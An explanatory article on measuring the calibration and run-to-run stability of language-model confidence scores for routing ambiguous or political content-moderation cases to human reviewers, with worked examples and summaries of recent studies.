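# How Steady a Language Model's Confidence Is on Ambiguous and Political Cases, and What That Means for Human Review

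## Confidence, ambiguity and deferral: the basic ideas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also used as classifiers and judges. For example, a platform can give a model a post and a rule, and the model returns a label such as "leave up" or "take down". Many systems pair the label with a confidence, a number for how likely the label is to be right, and pass low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, which is called deferral. Deferral works only if confidence is low on the cases that need a person. This is hard to achieve with ambiguous and political cases, and sometimes it is hard even to define which of them need a person.

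In an invented example, a user posts this the morning after a close county election: "Another 4,000 ballots turned up in the basement overnight. Funny how they always turn up." The platform prohibits users from claiming, without evidence, that an election was stolen. The user never states this directly, but many readers will infer it. A moderation model has to leave the post up or take it down. Suppose it answers "take down".

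### Four ways to get a confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its own full answer, then asks it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. Dividing by 100 gives the stated confidence, a value between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.8 for the ballot post. This method works with any model that returns text, but the number can be almost constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether or not they were right.

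Token probabilities are a measure of confidence computed inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each it computes a probability for every candidate. If the prompt offers "(A) leave up" and "(B) take down", the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's largest model of the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in this format. The model had to see the options first, because otherwise different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split its probability. For longer answers, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that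 the usual measure is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, often averaged over the answer's length.

Later training can make these probabilities less reliable. Chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer and tends to concentrate probability on them. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models were badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment flattening all the probabilities largely fixed the problem. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude and found that the confidence the models stated was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the error. Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. In experiments on Google's Gemma, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced it to internal activity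 just after the answer, which explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what any summary of the answer's token probabilities explained.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, combines the two approaches. The model first answers the question. It then gets a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and has to say whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". For the ballot post, the proposed answer would be "take down". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them.

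The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with the usual randomness in the model's output switched on, and count how often each answer comes up. If eight runs out of ten return "take down", the agreement is 0.8. With free-text answers, a person or another model must first group the replies that mean the same thing. Measuring agreement doesn't require access to the model's internals, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

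### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A confidence is calibrated if it matches frequency: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

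Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total.

Calibration alone is of little use for deferral. A model that returns 0.7 for every post, and is right on 70% of them, has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which posts a person should check. It lacks discrimination, the ability of the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

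The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows the calculation for four invented posts, with the majority vote of a panel of moderators as the right answer.

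| Post | Model's answer | Confidence | Panel's majority | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They stole this election, full stop." | take down | 0.9 | take down | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Opening hours of a polling station | leave up | 0.9 | leave up | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The ballots in the basement | take down | 0.8 | leave up | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| News item quoting a candidate's fraud claim | leave up | 0.6 | leave up | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

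The gaps add up to 0.82, so the Brier score is 0.205, only a little better than constant indecision. Nearly all of it comes from the ballot post. Had the model returned 0.6 there, with the same wrong answer, the score would have dropped to 0.135. AUROC is 0.67, since two of the three right answers have a higher confidence than the wrong one. In a single bin, on the other hand, average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of just 0.05. By that measure the model looks fine. (Four posts are far too few for a real estimate, of course.)

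The ranking of the four signals depends on which of these measures one uses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of the signals on 50 hard science questions with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did best when the task was to discard the least certain answers first, but 50 questions were too few to establish any of these differences. Larger comparisons tend to favour agreement. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming, and two that measure agreement among sampled answers did best overall. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement has about twice the resolution of stated confidence,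 meaning that it sorts answers into groups whose accuracy differs more, and advises against routing cases on the stated number alone. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated confidence or token probability does better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers. Agreement is probably the best single signal for someone who can afford the repeated sampling. But all these tests used questions with a known right answer, which the ballot post may not have.

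### Doubt in the model and doubt in the case

A model could be uncertain about the ballot post for two reasons. First, it may lack information about whether the county really found 4,000 ballots, since the count took place after its training ended. A news search would settle that. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and more knowledge removes it. Second, the model may have every fact and still be uncertain, because the post's second sentence can be read as an accusation or a grumble. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the case itself.

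The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the published definitions contradict each other even in toy examples. In one, a learner has narrowed things down to two hypotheses, one on which the answer is certainly yes and one on which it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. They also point out that ambiguity becomes reducible once a system can ask a question. A chatbot can ask its user what they meant. A moderation model usually cannot ask the author of a post, though it might fetch the rest of the thread, which would remove some of the ambiguity. It is therefore safest to call uncertainty aleatoric only relative to what a given system can find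 out.

A single confidence number does not separate the two, and ambiguity can push it in the wrong direction. To test this, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a unique answer, one had several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one left out a detail needed to answer it. They ran 16 confidence methods on five models and scored how well each method picked out the bad answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Every method scored lower on the questions with several valid answers, and on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, than on the clear questions alone. The score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 on the clear questions to 0.26 on those with several valid answers and 0.42 on the mixture.

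Measured uncertainty was too high when a question had several valid answers and too low when the question was ambiguous. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of 1/N, regardless of the model's knowledge. On ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, with less measured uncertainty than on the clear questions they got wrong. The experiment covered only question answering and included no reasoning models (those that write out a long chain of steps before answering), so applying its results to moderation is an inference. Still, the ballot post resembles the ambiguous questions, and a model that reads it as an accusation on every run would produce high agreement on a case that divides careful people.

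### When people disagree

Suppose the panel had ten moderators, and six voted to leave the ballot post up while four voted to take it down. The traditional approach keeps the majority label and discards the four votes as noise. Some disagreement is noise, because people misread instructions or click the wrong button, and a second look corrects it. But Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of it is plausible variation among people who are doing their best, and calls this human label variation. Annotators will agree on whether an image contains a bird, but they may have good reasons to disagree on whether a comment is toxic. Their disagreement is then information about the comment and the people who read it.

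*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models annotation statistically, with separate terms for what an annotator takes the right label to be and for how reliably the annotator expresses it. Only the second term represents error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people judged chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those were due to error alone. These proportions may not hold for moderation, where the rules are tighter and the moderators are trained, but they make "noise" a poor default explanation for disagreement.

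The definition of calibration requires a right answer, which ambiguous cases may not have. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They constructed an ideal predictor that returned the split of human judgments for every pair. Its top answer was always the majority answer, so its accuracy was 100%, but its confidence was lower wherever people had disagreed. As a result, its ECE was 0.25, which counts as badly miscalibrated. RoBERTa, an older language model, matched the majority on only 74% of the pairs but had a better ECE of 0.14.

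To fix this, they compare the model's probabilities with the human split, case by case. With two labels, the distance is the difference between the model's probability for one label and the share of people who chose it. The model gave "take down" a probability of 0.8 and 40% of the moderators chose it, so the distance is 0.4. A model that returned 0.4 would be at distance zero, and a reviewer could tell from its score that the post is contested. This method needs several human judgments for each test case, and most datasets have only one.

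### Three kinds of politically sensitive case

The ballot post raises three questions, each with its own standard of what "right" means.

Partisans dispute some factual claims, like whether a county found 4,000 ballots overnight and whether anything about them was irregular. An answer is right if it matches the evidence, such as the county's records, an audit or a court's findings. A model's confidence should therefore follow the evidence, not the split in public opinion. If half the public rejects a well-documented result, a model that gives it a confidence of 0.97 may be perfectly calibrated, and one that moves to 0.5 because people disagree is wrong. Evidence can be thin on the morning after an election, though, and confidence should then be low because nobody knows yet.

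Deciding whether the post asserts that someone stole the election means classifying a text under a contested rule, and no record settles it. The right answer can only be what people who know the rule decide when they apply it carefully, either as a ruling by whoever has the final say or as a split vote among trained moderators. Either can be used to check a model's confidence, though the two may give different results. Both also depend on who sits on the panel. Moderators in another country, or using another edition of the guidelines, might have voted eight to two.

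Whether a platform should remove insinuations about elections at all is a question of value. People who agree on every fact and on the meaning of every word may still differ over how to weigh free speech against trust in elections. If a model answers "yes, 90% sure", there is no agreed fact to check the 90% against, so one cannot count how often such answers turn out right or compute a Brier score, which requires an outcome $y_i$. One could score the model against a poll of what share of a population says yes, but the 90% would then be a forecast of opinion, not a probability of being right. One can still test whether the model gives the same number whenever it is asked the same question.

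Much of moderation consists of turning questions of value into rules, so that moderators do not have to reconsider those questions for every post. Rules never remove them completely. A moderator who has to decide whether "funny how they always turn up" counts as an assertion will often rely on a view of what the rule is for, and so has to consider the question of value again.

### Deferral in outline

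A deferral system consists of a score for each case, a threshold, and a queue of reviewers for cases below it. With a threshold of 0.85, the model in the table would decide two of its four posts alone, both correctly, and send the ballot post and the news item to the reviewers. They would correct the model's one mistake and spend some time on a post it had classified correctly. Coverage, the share of cases decided without a human, would be 50%.

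The way the threshold is set determines which property of the score matters. If reviewers have time for 200 posts a day, the system can send them the 200 with the lowest scores, and only the order of the scores matters. If the threshold stands for a tolerable rate of error, as in "act alone only when at least 95% sure", the scores must be calibrated. The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is compared with the use of a reviewer's time. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of cheap content moderation, treats this as a value judgment and deliberately leaves it open.

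The same study warns that a model's confidence can be high on the posts people disagree about most, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, so those posts never reach the review queue. The ballot post would be one of them if the model had returned 0.95 instead of 0.8. Random variation between runs could also keep it out of the queue. If the post scores 0.8 on one run and 0.9 on the next, a threshold of 0.85 sends it to a person the first time and has the model take it down the second time, even though the text is unchanged.

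## Measuring whether confidence stays steady

"Variance in confidence" can mean three things, one of which is variation between runs on the same post. A model can vary a lot in one of these ways and not at all in the others.

### Three meanings of variance

Suppose the model reads the ballot post five times with the same prompt. It answers "take down" every time, with confidences of 0.82, 0.78, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.81. The within-item spread measures how much these scores vary from one reading to the next. It would be zero for a perfectly steady model.

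Variance can also mean the spread across different cases. The four posts used earlier to calculate a Brier score had confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.14. This spread shows whether the model treats posts differently at all, which it must do for deferral to work.

Other writers call confidence unsteady when it differs between groups of cases. In those four posts, the model's confidence averages 0.90 on the two plain ones and 0.70 on the insinuation and the quoted fraud claim. The gap, here 0.20, measures how much less confident the model is on a certain type of case, such as posts on which people disagree.

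The sentence "the model's confidence varies more on political posts" is ambiguous. It could mean that repeated readings of one political post differ more, that political posts differ more from each other, or that their average confidence differs from that of other posts. The distinction matters because averaging several readings of each post reduces the noise in its score but won't close a gap in average confidence between political and other posts.

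### The signed score

Within-item spread is easy to get wrong when the model's answer changes. Suppose we ask the model four times whether the ballot post asserts that someone stole the election, and it replies "yes, 90%", "no, 90%", "yes, 90%" and "no, 90%". The stated confidence is always 90%, so its spread is zero and the model appears perfectly steady, even though it reversed its answer three times.

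The signed score avoids this problem by always giving the probability of the same answer. One chooses a reference answer, here "yes", and converts each stated confidence $c$:

$$s = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the model answers "yes"} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the model answers "no"} \end{cases}$$

The four replies become 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.46, close to the largest possible for four readings.

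The conversion assumes that a model that is 90% sure of "no" gives "yes" the other 10%. Reversing the question can test this. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models for the probability that an answer was incorrect and subtracted it from one. If the result differs from the confidence the model states when asked directly, the difference comes from the wording and belongs in the within-item spread.

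With three or more labels, an answer of "no, 90%" doesn't show how to divide the remaining 10% among the other labels. It is better to ask for a probability for each label or count how often the model chooses each one. *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) uses counts. The model labels a news article and three rewritten versions of it, and if it labels three of the four "biased", the score for "biased" is 0.75. This score already refers to a fixed label, so it needs no conversion.

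### One change at a time

An experiment on steadiness starts with a fixed set of cases. Everything except the one thing under test has to stay the same, including the text of each post, the rule, any surrounding thread, the model version and its settings. The set should include clear cases as well as contested ones, because a confidence spread of 0.05 on contested posts is hard to interpret without the spread on clear ones.

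The simplest approach is to vary only the run, by sending the identical prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) used this design to study how models summarise customer complaints, with ten runs for each combination of model and question in its main comparison. It counted unusable answers instead of retrying until the model gave a usable one. A moderation experiment should do the same with refusals and missing numbers, which may be more common on political posts.

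How much the runs differ depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, but the runs are still only nearly identical. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, explains that the order of calculations on the graphics chips varies with the hardware and with how many requests are processed together. The resulting rounding differences are occasionally large enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. This could change a confidence score from "0.8" to "0.9" when the two are about equally probable.

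*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how temperature affects whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refuses a request. A single run matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the single run was one of the five. Confidence may also behave differently from refusals. It makes sense to test at the temperature the working system uses, but some services don't let users set it. Bagal and colleagues used each provider's default because the interfaces had no common temperature control.

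The next step is to vary the wording. Usually one instruction asks for a label and another asks for a confidence, and it is best to test rewordings of each separately. A test can also hold the label fixed and ask again only for the confidence, as Meyer and colleagues did. This isolates the confidence question, whereas letting the model answer both again shows what the whole system would do.

Rewording the post itself is riskier. One rewrite that Salimian and colleagues used changes "strongly criticized" to "didn't weakly criticize", which a reader could take to mean no criticism at all. In the ballot post, replacing "funny" with its near-synonym "suspicious" would turn a hint into something close to an accusation. If the model's confidence then changed, the model would be reacting correctly to a different post. A person therefore needs to check that rewrites of political texts keep the original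 meaning.

Answer order matters when a prompt lists options, so half the readings should use "(A) leave up, (B) take down" and the other half the reverse. The record needs to contain the label rather than the letter, or the swap will look like a change in the model's answer.

The last thing to vary is the scale. A prompt can ask for a number from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, or for a phrase such as "likely". The researcher then converts every answer to a value between 0 and 1, and the conversion itself can create differences. On one published scale, "almost certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that answers in words can't reach the 0.99 it might have given as a number.

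Changing one thing at a time lets evaluators identify what caused the spread in confidence. The record for each reading should include the answer, the confidence, the full reply, and the wording, order and scale used.

Repeated readings are informative only if they are independent. JCGM (2008), the international guide to uncertainty in measurement, tells laboratories to check how much of the procedure each repetition repeats. For example, if zeroing the instrument is part of a measurement, they should zero it every time. For a moderation system, this means retrieving the thread and rebuilding the prompt for each run, if the live system works that way. Ten confidences requested in a single conversation are not independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input for the later ones. The guide also suggests comparing the average of the first half of the readings with that of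 the second half to detect drift. This is useful with a hosted model, which the provider may update during an experiment.

### Spread and threshold crossings

The usual measure of within-item spread is the standard deviation of the signed scores. For case $i$ with $K$ readings $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iK}$ and mean $\bar{s}_i$, it is

$$\text{SD}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_{ik} - \bar{s}_i)^2}$$

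The five readings of the ballot post, 0.82, 0.78, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.81, have a mean of 0.80. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0070. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.042.

Even with this small spread, a system that acts alone at 0.8 and above would take the post down on three of the five readings and send it to a reviewer on the other two. The same spread around a mean of 0.95 would almost never change what happens to the post. Researchers should therefore report the threshold-crossing rate, the share of cases whose confidence crosses the threshold, as well as the standard deviation. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed, changed only the confidence question, and found that 4% to 9% of answers crossed 0.8.

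With more than two readings per case, there are two ways to count crossings. One is to count every case that has at least one reading on each side of the threshold, but this rate grows with the number of readings. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold on any given run. The chance of seeing both sides is 18% with two runs and 65% with ten, although the model is equally steady in both experiments. The other way is to take the share of pairs of readings that fall on different sides, which has the same expected value however many runs there are. If $m$ of the $K$ readings are below the threshold, that share is

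$$\frac{m(K-m)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

For the ballot post, this share is 2 × 3 / 10, or 0.6. The average share over all cases estimates how often a second reading would have changed the decision about whether to involve a person.

A threshold on stated confidence becomes two thresholds on the signed score. With "take down" as the reference answer and a threshold of 0.8, the system removes posts that score 0.8 or more, leaves up those that score 0.2 or less, and sends the rest to a reviewer. A crossing is any move between these three zones. The worst kind is a move between removal and leaving up, as when a post's score alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. No reviewer sees the post, and whether it stays up depends on the run. A count based on stated confidence misses this crossing because the stated confidence is 0.9 both times.

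Pairs from the same readings are not independent, and any interval around these rates has to account for that. Bagal and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling complete runs. For a rate averaged over many posts, it is natural to resample whole posts, each with all its readings.

### Separating case, wording and run

After varying each thing alone, one can vary wording and run together and calculate how much each contributes. The standard tool is a nested variance model, in which each case has several wordings and each wording has several runs:

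$$s_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $s_{ijk}$ is the signed score for case $i$ under wording $j$ on run $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ is how far the case lies from that average, $b_{ij}$ is the shift that the wording causes on that case, and $e_{ijk}$ is what remains, the variation from run to run. If the three terms are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

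The case variance is the spread across cases, and the other two variances together make up the within-item spread. ISO (2005), a technical specification from the international standards body, applies this kind of analysis to laboratory measurements.

Suppose the ballot post gets five readings under each of three wordings. The averages for the wordings are 0.72, 0.80 and 0.88, and within each wording the standard deviation is 0.042, as before. The run variance is 0.042², or about 0.00175. The variance of the three averages is 0.0064, but a little of that is leftover run noise, equal to the run variance divided by the five runs:

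$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = 0.0064 - \frac{0.00175}{5} = 0.00605$$

The within-item variance is then 0.00605 + 0.00175 = 0.0078, which gives a standard deviation of 0.088. Wording accounts for more than three quarters of that variance. Repeating a single wording a thousand times would have measured the standard deviation from sampling, 0.042, very precisely but missed the larger effect of wording. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against substituting repeated sampling for varied wording. Agreement across repeated samples at one prompt reflects only the randomness of the sampling, so measuring the effect of an instruction's wording requires an experiment that varies the wording.

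The model also helps to decide how to divide a fixed number of calls. Fifteen calls can cover fifteen runs of one wording, five runs of each of three wordings, or one run of each of fifteen wordings. With the variances above, the standard error of the post's average score is 0.079 in the first design, 0.046 in the second and 0.023 in the third. The third design gives the most precise average, but it cannot separate the spread due to wording from the spread due to chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models benchmark scores with separate terms for the system, the item, the judge and the run, notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor" and uses three runs.

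If every case has the same set of wordings, researchers can also split the wording effect into two parts. The first is a shift common to all cases, such as when one phrasing lowers every score by 0.05. This is fairly harmless because lowering the threshold by 0.05 cancels it. The second part varies from case to case, so it changes which posts go to reviewers, and adjusting the threshold can't correct it.

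How far the wording variance applies beyond the experiment depends on how the wordings were chosen. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three families of prompts as a sample from the wider range of strategies people commonly use. On that view, the variance predicts what an untested prompt would do, but only if the tested wordings resemble those people would actually write. Three small edits by one researcher probably differ less than prompts written by three separate teams.

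Condensing the result into a single reliability ratio, the case variance divided by the total variance, makes it depend heavily on the choice of cases. For example, a model might be equally steady on two sets of posts, with a within-item standard deviation of 0.05 on both. The ratio would be 0.97 on a mixed set whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, but 0.50 on a set of contested posts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

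A reliability ratio can change with how much the cases differ from one another, even when the model's error rate stays the same. Zhu showed this with a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, graded 180 short science answers and made errors on 4.72% of its verdicts. The coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations at the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the average coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability ratio for contested posts therefore can't be interpreted unless the spread of the posts is reported with it. Reporting the within-item spread in units of probability avoids this problem.

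### How many runs are enough

A standard deviation is itself an estimate, and with few readings it is a poor one. For normally distributed readings, its relative error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}$$

With ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of 1/√18, or 24%, of the standard deviation. JCGM gives exact values of 52% for three readings, 36% for five, 16% for twenty and 10% for fifty. The ballot post's standard deviation of 0.042, from five readings, therefore has a standard error of about 0.015, which makes it hard to distinguish from a true value of 0.03 or 0.06. The formula is a rough guide at best, because stated confidences are not normally distributed: they tend to be round numbers and cannot exceed 1. A model that gives 0.9 in nineteen runs out of twenty and 0.2 in the other will usually give 0.9 in all five runs of a short test, so its confidence will look perfectly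 steady.

Estimating the average spread over many cases requires far fewer runs per case. If 200 posts have the same true spread, three runs of each yield 400 independent pieces of information about it (two per post), and the relative error falls to 1/√800, about 3.5%. Real posts differ in how steady they are, so the actual error will be larger and will depend mostly on the number of posts, with more runs of each adding little. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the equivalent for programming tests and found that, averaged over 16 models, about 80% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the interval around the typical model's average score by only about 14%.

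For deferral, however, the minority of cases that change from run to run matter most. A reasonable design is to read every case three times, then use the remaining budget on cases close to the threshold, with perhaps twenty more readings each. The estimates for those cases should use only the new readings, because cases selected when their first three scores happened to disagree would look less steady than they are if those scores were included.

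### Steady but uninformative

A model scores well on all these measures by returning the same number. Bagal and colleagues stress that theirs measure stability and not correctness, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer. Confidence can also stay steady because it does not depend on the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues designed three measures that together detect this problem in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

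Let $f(y, x, t)$ be the confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$ under prompt $t$. A confidence method is robust if two equivalent prompts $t$ and $t'$ never move it by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ while the answer stays the same:

$$|f(y, x, t) - f(y, x, t')| \le \varepsilon$$

A method for estimating confidence is stable if two answers $y$ and $y'$ with the same meaning, such as "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein", have confidences within $\varepsilon$ of each other under the same prompt. It is sensitive if two answers with different meanings have confidences more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

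To measure robustness, they take the standard deviation of the confidence across prompts for each of $N$ questions, average it, and subtract the result from 1:

$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}_{m}\, f(y_i^{(m)}, x_i, t_m)$$

The standard deviation covers only prompts $t_m$ whose answer means the same as the answer to a default prompt. The formula for stability is the same, except that the prompt is fixed and the standard deviation is over repeated answers. These answers are grouped by meaning, and the calculation uses the largest group.

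For sensitivity, they compare the largest group of answers, $Y^{\max}$, with the smallest, $Y^{\min}$. Let $\Delta(A, B)$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group $A$ and an answer from group $B$. Then

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\Delta(Y_i^{\max}, Y_i^{\min}) - \Delta(Y_i^{\max}, Y_i^{\max})\right|$$

Subtracting the second term removes differences in confidence that exist even among answers with the same meaning. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 for every "take down" answer on a post and 0.2 for every "leave up" answer, its sensitivity on that post is 0.7, whereas if it gives 0.9 for both, its sensitivity is zero.

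Xia and colleagues first show in a simulation why calibration cannot detect the difference. They generate 100,000 questions, each with a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1, and ten answers per question, each of which is right with probability $1-d$. Four artificial methods assign confidences to the answers. An oracle gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. A question-only method gives $1-d$ to every answer. A random method gives 1 with probability $1-d$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer is right. The fourth method gives 0.5 to every answer.

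| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The question-only method is almost perfectly calibrated, and it separates right answers from wrong ones well across questions (AUROC 0.83) because hard questions have more wrong answers. But it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which only its sensitivity of zero shows.

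They then tested ten real methods on eleven models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families and ranged from 7 to 123 billion parameters where the size is known. To measure robustness, they asked each question with ten differently worded instructions and had the model always pick the most probable token. To measure stability and sensitivity, they had each model answer each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Two human checkers approved at least 96% of a sample of these groupings. The table gives averages over the models for five of the methods, on school science questions (SciQ) and on questions about often obscure people and things (PopQA).

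| Method | Robustness, SciQ / PopQA | Stability, SciQ / PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ / PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Classifier reading the model's state after the answer | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
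| Classifier reading the model's state before the answer | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Stated confidence looks excellent in the first two columns of results, but it changed by only 0.03 to 0.07 when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On PopQA it was steady but poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. Across all the methods and models, steadier confidence tended to be less sensitive to such changes in meaning, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between stability and sensitivity. Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, but not consistently.

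The classifier that reads the model's state before the answer is a real version of the simulated question-only method. It can't take the answer into account, yet it had the best average rank across all six measures. It can still be useful for deferral, which requires identifying the hard cases. On PopQA, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.66 for stated confidence. Ignoring the answer does more harm when a system has to choose between answers, or when its answer to the same case changes from run to run.

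Some features of the measures make confidence look steadier than it is. Xia and colleagues calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of readings, so for numbers between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed 0.5. The robustness scale therefore runs from 0.5 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. The average also hides extreme cases. A method whose confidence swings between 0 and 1 on 4% of questions, and never moves on the rest, can still score 0.98. On a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti, for example, the largest Mistral model gave equivalent answers to all ten prompts, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five.

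Leaving out prompts that changed the answer has a similar effect. The calculation kept 64% to 88% of the prompts, depending on the question set. A signed score would have moved most on the dropped prompts, so these results cannot rule out the "yes, 90%", "no, 90%" pattern.

The sensitivity measure ignores which answer gets the higher confidence. Llama 3.3 70B was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Its stated confidence was 0.00 when it gave the correct answer, "concave", and 1.00 when it answered "convex", yet its sensitivity score was a perfect 1.00. When a question has a right answer, evaluators should also check that the model is more confident in that answer.

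Measured steadiness also depends on which instruction one rewords. When Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer, stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.986. When they reworded the question about confidence, it was 0.913. The average standard deviation was 0.014 in the first case and 0.087 in the second, about six times as much. Their explanation is that rewording the instruction to answer rarely changed the answer, so the model then faced almost the same confidence question as before. They tested seven versions of the confidence question, with different number scales, different words for confidence, and verbal phrases in place of numbers. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble, especially when they had to pick a phrase from a lettered list. A study that rewords only the instruction to answer can therefore find near-perfect steadiness and miss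 most of the variation.

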